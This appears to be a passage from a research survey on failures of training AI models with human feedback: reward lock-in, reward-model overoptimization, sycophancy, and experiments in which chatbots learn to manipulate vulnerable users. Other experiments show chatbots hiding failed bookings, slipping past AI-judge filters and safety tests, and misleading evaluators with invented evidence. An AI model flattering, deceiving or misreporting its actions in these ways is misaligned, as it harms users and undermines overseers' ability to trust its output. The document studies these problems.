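Trusting the past self instead should leave the system no reason to alter Bob's original wishes, but this protects him only if he starts with views worth protecting. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his feedback, the policy that best serves his original wishes keeps him one, and draws him back if he recovers. The researchers call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user with unhealthy patterns of thought and then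 encourages those patterns, although he would have come to question them. Derek's case shows the opposite problem, because serving his original ambition makes him a poet, and he then scores every step at −10.

The "natural shifts" approach allows for changes that would have happened anyway, so it doesn't hold people to the values they started with. But it doesn't reward the system for helping someone grow in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, and a system following it still pushes Derek into poetry. The constrained version forbids the system from altering the person's development at all. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this permits is doing nothing.

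The reason to trust the later self is that people often judge an experience better in hindsight. Here, that trust gives the system complete freedom, because the system made the self that judges. Even in a single step, the system earns a reward of 100 for showing Bob a conspiracy theory and 10 for doing nothing.

A developer could avoid all this by choosing a reflective self whose judgment is best, in the spirit of Firth and Yudkowsky. That works if the choice is right, but nothing in the model shows which choice is right. Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two alike, although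 many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

The last option is the researchers' own proposal. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the average total score that state of mind $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy qualifies only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

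Among the policies that qualify, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This permits some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, and Diana's tired self vetoes the nudges. The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for an assistant that people already use at work every day.

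Toy examples like these prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. For example, someone who thinks a life of unhappy ambition can be worth living may want the assistant to encourage Derek. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct rule, and that developers will have to choose between excessive caution and hard judgments about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

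### Does retraining keep the record fresh?

Spizzirri argues that any fixed record of human values, whether a reward model or a written constitution, will fail as AI systems become more capable and independent. The argument combines three claims. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to value, as David Hume observed. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin held, so one score can't represent them fully. And using AI changes the world in ways that alter what our words for values mean.

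For example, a developer might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could then mean either clear or faithful, and the developer can't determine from the original record which to want. Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies undermine one another. A system could keep separate scores for separate values to avoid forcing them onto one scale, but the meaning of those values would shift as people used the system.

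Spizzirri accepts that retraining is the right direction but says it produces only "a fresher dead snapshot", which the system treats as a fixed target until the next update. People also make new comparisons in the old vocabulary. Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values form through continuing interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable.

The claim about vocabulary is the weakest part. People have learned to distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones, and a developer can now put that distinction into the raters' instructions. Developers can revise the principles as well as the data, as Anthropic showed by replacing its 2023 constitution. Hume's point applies to retraining no more than to learning through constant interaction, which also relies on facts about what people say and do. The argument about delay is stronger. A snapshot may be good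 enough while the world changes slowly, but it becomes dangerous if a system can exploit the snapshot's errors faster than the developer can update it. Spizzirri accepts fixed records for limited tools under outside supervision.

Carroll and colleagues raise a different problem, which more frequent updates wouldn't solve. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, asking him again produces an accurate record of what he now wants. Retraining corrects for changes that come from elsewhere in the world, but it provides no way to distinguish them from changes that the system caused.

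Such changes could build up in the earlier example, where training at $\beta = 3$ from an even start turned 70% support for answer A into a policy that gave A 93% of the time. Suppose that before each retraining, people's opinions move a tenth of the way towards the mix of answers they have seen, and that the developer always restarts from the same even model. Support for A rises to 72% in the next set of comparisons, 75% in the one after that, 81% after five rounds and 88% after ten. Each reward model is accurate about the people it learned from, and the developer sees growing agreement with the system. At $\beta = 1$, opinions would not change.

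The one-tenth shift is an assumption, and real opinions may move less or in the other direction. A developer could check by comparing users' opinions with those of similar people who don't use the system, though this gets harder as more people use it or read its output. Researchers have also looked for signs of such lock-in in records of real conversations.

### Persuasion, learning and manipulation

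Systems are often meant to change people's minds. A tutor that left its students' views and tastes unchanged would be a poor one. Suppose a chatbot persuades two users to stop eating meat, and a year later both are glad they changed. It gave the first user an accurate account of how farms treat animals, along with the best opposing arguments. It spent weeks winning the second user's trust and then made her feel that doubting it would be a betrayal.

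Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests from the debate over nudges, which are small changes in how institutions present choices, meant to steer what people do. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Both users approve afterwards, so this test can't identify the manipulation. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, objects that the nudge may have produced the approval, and he requires people's agreement both before and after. His test would protect Bob. But if neither user wanted to give up meat beforehand, it rules out both the honest argument and the emotional pressure. It also permits flattering someone who enjoyed flattery all along.

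The two conversations changed the user's mind in different ways, and scores for the outcome don't reflect that difference. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can also score the change from one state of mind to another. Alice made this kind of judgment in her first instruction, when she asked the assistant not to go along with a later change of heart. But her views about how she should change can themselves change, and a system could influence those views too.

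Another test is whether the user would still endorse the change after learning exactly how it came about. The first user probably would, since the facts and arguments remain good reasons once she knows why the chatbot presented them. The second might feel betrayed. This test comes closer to what people mean by manipulation. But a user who depends on the chatbot may forgive its methods, so her answer can't be the only evidence.

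Norms for a role have the advantage that people outside the conversation can apply them. Suppose the rule is that an assistant must give accurate reasons and must not use a user's attachment to it as leverage. Someone who never spoke to the chatbot could check the transcript against this rule without deciding which version of the user is right. They would need the whole transcript, because each reply to the second user might look kind and reasonable when a rater compares it with one alternative.

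## Experiments that train models on flawed feedback

The theorems describe ideal training on unlimited comparisons. To see what happens in practice, researchers have trained models on feedback with a known flaw. They also need a measure of quality that the flaw doesn't affect. Chatbot answers, unlike Atari games, have no true score, so researchers had to build a substitute.

### Training against a stand-in for people

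Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model, which could rate far more answers than they could have paid people to read.

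As optimisation continued, the smaller model's scores kept rising. The gold model's scores rose at first and later fell, so the policy was getting worse by the standard that its reward model was supposed to represent. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and let $R$ be the change in gold score since the start. Then

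$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

for best-of-$N$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The number $a$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ isn't optimisation pressure.) Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under the second, it is back where it started at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

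If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, best-of-$N$ sampling works best with about 150 samples per answer, and about 24 million samples would wipe out the gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model because each training step builds on the one before. The researchers chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

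Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting model. A penalty for straying from the starting model made training stop sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

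They also used their formula to predict the effect of fresh feedback. If a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be $b\,d\ln k$ higher than with a single round. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$, so each round adds less than the last. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations, again with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

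Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\ln M$, further optimisation gains nothing, and they warn that it risks overoptimisation. Taken literally, the formula means that a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the improvement. The formula levels off and doesn't turn down, so it supports Gao and colleagues' finding that there is a limit to useful optimisation, but not their estimate of how much quality falls beyond it.

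The chief weakness of all three experiments is that they treat the gold model's scores as the truth, whatever its faults. If InstructGPT's raters favoured confident answers, the gold model probably learned to score them higher too, and the experiment would count added confidence as better quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out the gap between what raters choose and what people want, and they cite the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Their curves therefore show only the harm from learning raters' choices imperfectly, and any harm from the choices themselves would be additional.

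### Flattering answers against true ones

Sycophancy is a fault of the second kind, since raters may really prefer the flattering answer. Perez and colleagues provided early evidence of it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave RLHF-trained models multiple-choice questions from users who first described themselves and their views, for example on politics or philosophy, and the models tended to pick answers that matched the user's views. However, users don't typically state their politics before asking a multiple-choice question, and the tests couldn't establish whether raters' preferences caused the sycophancy.

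Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied both problems in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests. In one test, the user doubted the chatbot's answer and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%, affecting Llama 2 the most and GPT-4 the least. The chatbots also gave warmer feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like them. All five models date from 2023, so these scores can't be used as estimates for the chatbots of 2026.

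To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of that size. If agreement wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, then by the arithmetic given earlier, training at $\beta = 3$ raises a 20% share of agreeing answers to 34%.

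Sharma and colleagues then compared flattering answers with truthful ones. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Paid raters, five for each pair of answers, also tended to choose explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

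The comparison favoured flattery because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, according to another reward model, but hadn't selected the corrections this way. They wanted to imitate a very capable flatterer, so the results aren't typical of everyday chatbot answers. However, the raters were judging somebody else's misconception, which favoured the corrections. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people judge worse when the mistaken belief is their own, so users might have chosen flattery more often. Unlike users at home, the raters had no internet access.

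A reward model that sometimes prefers flattery doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. The mixed result fits the covariance theorem, under which sycophancy can rise or fall depending on which answers the starting model produces.

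Later analysis suggests that raters play a smaller role in sycophancy than it first appeared, and that their role varies with context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, along with two other collections, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Raters' preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often came where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree also varied with the subject and the raters' instructions. A developer might therefore find little sycophancy in the data as a whole and still have a serious problem on some topics.

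### Training on simulated users

The experiments described so far used paid raters or a model of them. Developers also have a cheaper signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product's users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what a chatbot might learn from these ratings if some users could be manipulated. They simulated the users because they didn't want to try this on real people.

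The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations of one or two turns with a second language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both sets, and began the next round with the updated chatbot. They used a method that learns from single ratings, because a user who gives a thumbs-up isn't comparing two answers.

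The conversations came in four kinds, built from about 128,000 different openings:

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user confides in a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
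| A user asks whether to try something harmful | Later replies, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To play down the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

At the start, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her workplace. The trained chatbot praised the plan as clever and advised her on avoiding detection. The booking result resembles Lang and colleagues' theoretical example of an agent that hides error messages. Nobody rewarded lying as such, but the user couldn't see that the booking had failed and gave lower ratings when told.

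In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, since most people with a gambling problem probably don't want a chatbot to encourage their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into one group that rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits and another that rewarded good advice. Each user had a short profile, like those a chatbot might store in its memory. The profiles described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and users in the second as independent.

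Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the group got smaller. The majority's ratings outweigh the minority's when everyone gets the same answer, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can answer each differently. In the exact solution given earlier, training reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so the ideal policy for a vulnerable user's prompt doesn't depend on how common such prompts are, although the chatbot learns the behaviour more slowly when they are rare.

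The profiles made the vulnerable users easy to spot, so the researchers tried weaker clues, this time with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the only difference was the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, both groups opened their conversations identically, and the chatbot could distinguish them only by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the clues are unreliable, more of the harm falls on ordinary users, whose low ratings discourage the behaviour. Vulnerable users are therefore safer if the chatbot has less information about them, which is an argument against training on user ratings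 and stored personal details together.

The researchers repeated the main experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and found similar harm. They used conversations of only one or two turns, so they can't say much about slow manipulation. They had tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't noticeably increase.

### Safety training and AI judges as remedies

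Williams and colleagues tried to reduce such behaviour by mixing safety examples into each round of training. They drew the examples from two public collections of human judgments, including the one from Bai and colleagues. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour barely declined. General examples of good conduct may teach a chatbot little about the particular users who reward bad conduct.

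The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a different language model, reject harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best everywhere. In the therapy conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

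In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these replies through. Users who are falsely told that they have a ticket will eventually find out. The new behaviour may be harder to detect, because a user who decides not to travel may never suspect anything.

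Williams and colleagues also checked whether standard safety tests would have caught the problem, by running the trained chatbots on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. Scores often hardly changed, even for chatbots trained only on vulnerable users. The scores of the therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not eliminate the harmful behaviour, so a developer relying on the scores could have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. These tests average over general questions, while the harm appeared only with particular users. The developer could have found it only by examining conversations like those in training, which outside testers usually can't see.

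When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained it on such reasoning. A developer looking for openly stated plans to manipulate users would have found few, although some of the reasoning accepted deceiving users for the users' own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this isn't firm evidence of what caused the behaviour.

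### Competing for an audience

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward particular kinds of bad behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked a simulated audience only which of two messages it preferred. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, 20 people with different biographies. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of them preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons for its choices.

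The trained models usually won more often than the originals, with win rates up to 7.5 percentage points above 50%. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for the version that also learned from the audience's reasons.

| Messages with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
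| Campaign messages with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful. Audience members saw only the messages, so they couldn't know that the listing for a smartwatch case described as silicone didn't mention that material, or that a post had raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. Models could therefore win votes with invented details without being penalized for them.

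The percentages in El and Zou's abstract make the changes look larger than they are. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. El and Zou pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from a different training run, in which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. Disinformation in Qwen's posts did rise by a large percentage, but Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training. Counting populist rhetoric as a harm is also open to dispute, since El and Zou accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

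El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% relative to the untrained models. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The GPT-4o checks add more uncertainty. They were compared with human labels on 20 messages for each fault, half of which GPT-4o had flagged. The two sets of labels agreed well for most faults, but ten flagged and ten unflagged messages are too few to measure an error rate of one or two per cent, and several of the rates in the table are about that size.

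### From simulated users to real ones

A simulation can show that a certain pattern of ratings is enough to produce a certain behaviour. The 2% result, for example, shows that ordinary training can teach even a chatbot with safety training to identify the users who reward harmful advice, if they leave clues about who they are. The researchers can also test remedies fairly because, unlike a company running a real product, they know which users are vulnerable and can see what the chatbot does with each group.

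The experiment doesn't show how often real users behave this way. Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, and some of those choices favored their result. The booking tool always failed, and people who took up a harmful activity always enjoyed it at first. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough, which is plausible given how many people use chatbots. But those users would also have to rate replies, and do so consistently enough for training to pick up the pattern. Real ratings are sparse and noisy, while every simulated user rated every reply.

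Real users, unlike simulated ones, can also discover false claims after the conversation ends. A traveller who finds no hotel room on arrival can go back and complain, and a buyer can return a smartwatch case that isn't silicone. El and Zou expect that real users might use what they know to punish invented claims, which could reduce the harm. Simulated users may also have preferences that people don't share. A language model choosing between two messages may favour the one that sounds most like its own writing, and training would then exploit that preference.

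To compare the simulated audience with people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for short descriptions of electronics. The study didn't test whether people also rewarded the false claims. Fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches contained one, so false claims can't account for much of its lead.

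Testing the more serious findings on people would be harder. Williams and colleagues would have had to release a chatbot to vulnerable users and repeatedly retrain it on their ratings while it learned to encourage their addictions. They judged that this would be very costly and might be unethical. They instead cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators about factual questions and computer code, where mistakes harmed nobody.

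## Experiments on how well people judge AI answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure how often people judge an AI system's output correctly, and whether training the system on human approval makes correct judgment harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both for reading comprehension and programming.

### Wrong answers that look right

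In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

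For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests per program.

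| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers from the trained models, although training had barely improved the models at either task. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's answers wrongly more than half the time. They put at least as much effort into checking the trained models, using the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and writing slightly more tests for the trained programming model.

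When the original reading model gave a wrong answer, its argument often contradicted itself, for instance by supporting one option at the start and the other at the end. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator and the original model's didn't, even though the trained model's program passed only 27% of the dataset's full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%.

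Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the reading result, because no person supplied the reward. It shows that a model trained to pass a few simple tests will also fool people who rely on a few simple tests. In the reading task, the reward did come from human judgments. Unlike the raters in Lang and colleagues' theory, the evaluators had all the information they needed, but nobody could read all 5,000 tokens in the three minutes allowed. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or more skilled evaluators would have closed the gap.

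### Haste, carelessness and strain

Short time limits are realistic. *Pander Score*, a 2026 paper on measuring sycophancy, reports that the median paid rater checking an AI grader's work spent 49 seconds on each item, though a typical item would take about 82 seconds to read. Raters who take more care still disagree. The verdicts of Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators had a correlation of only 0.63 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

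Developers can remove some careless mistakes by asking several people and taking a majority vote. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, from an average of five or six raters, were right 80.6%. Voting helps much less with mistakes that raters share.

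Raters may make the same mistakes because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Suppose rested raters choose the franker of two answers 60% of the time and exhausted raters choose it 35% of the time. If half the comparisons come from exhausted raters, the franker answer wins only 47.5% of the time overall, and the reward model learns to prefer the less frank one.

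Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and report no results. They would look for signs of the bias in the language of publicly available models, but testing some of their predictions would require records that only developers hold, such as what a rater had worked on earlier in the day. They concede that most public evidence of strain is about people who screen harmful content, and that there is less about people who compare chatbot answers.

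### Flattery and the person who receives it

Personal advice rarely has a known correct answer, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/AmITheAsshole as a reference point. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The researchers gave eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the writer at fault. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. The finding held when the researchers used the judgments of paid online workers instead, which matters because forum users may have unusual standards.

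Their other two tests are harder to interpret because the reported rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user did. In one test, the models endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In the other, which used general requests for advice, they endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of 6,560 replies to the harmful statements took a side, so endorsements made up roughly a tenth of its replies to these statements. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer systems have since replaced.

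Cheng and colleagues then tested how such endorsement affects people. In a live experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half to a version that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the second did. They were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, taking the initiative or changing their behaviour. They also rated the chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

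In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply, and the effects on judgment were larger. Telling them that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. A warmer or more mechanical style didn't change their judgments. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

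Because these experiments compare endorsement with disapproval, they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. They also mostly measured intentions immediately after one conversation, and didn't find out whether anyone later apologised.

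The ratings are the main problem for a developer who trains on user feedback. People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". The other person in the quarrel, who might have disagreed, gave no rating. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention that person's point of view, so users had less reason to notice that it was missing.

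### How the exchange changes the judge

An AI system can flatter people by confirming what they already think, but it can also give them a bias they didn't have or strengthen a slight one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

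The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", its tilt was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every group as sad, since that was the best available guess for each one. In the earlier example, optimisation similarly turned a 70% majority into a near-certainty.

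A second group of 50 people then judged new faces, and saw the network's answer only after giving their own. Their initial answers still drifted towards the network's. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before they had seen any of its answers, and this rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% by the last block of trials. People who saw answers from other people showed no drift. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them, and 11% of the time when another person did. Part of the difference came from the network's stronger bias and part from the AI label, because people followed the same answers more readily if they thought an AI had produced them.

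The worked example on changing values assumed that people's opinions move 10% of the way towards what a system shows them before each retraining. In this experiment they moved about 40% of the way on average. That figure probably doesn't apply to politics or morals, where people hold firmer views than they do about faces they glimpsed for half a second. Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they tested one round of the feedback loop and inferred that it would continue.

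The influence can be beneficial. In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased algorithm pulled their estimates towards its own. The two algorithms influenced people equally strongly, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users is therefore a poor way to measure whether a chatbot has swayed them.

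*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion on contested questions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model that was trying to change their minds, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further.

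The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters needed a minute and a half to write about 50. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

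Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05), and feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Users who rated such a conversation for how informative it was would probably have rewarded the false claims along with the true ones. The study didn't train a model on such ratings, but simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest what might happen if someone did.

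The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' influence had disappeared. Ratings give little protection against this influence because users and paid raters usually give them immediately, when it is strongest. The participants were also paid to stay in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a user could leave.

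### Giving the judge better help

Researchers who work on oversight reasonably reply that people needn't judge alone. An AI system could point out mistakes for them, two systems could argue opposite sides, or people could judge only the cases where they do better than a machine. The abilities that let one model write a convincing wrong answer might also let another model expose it.

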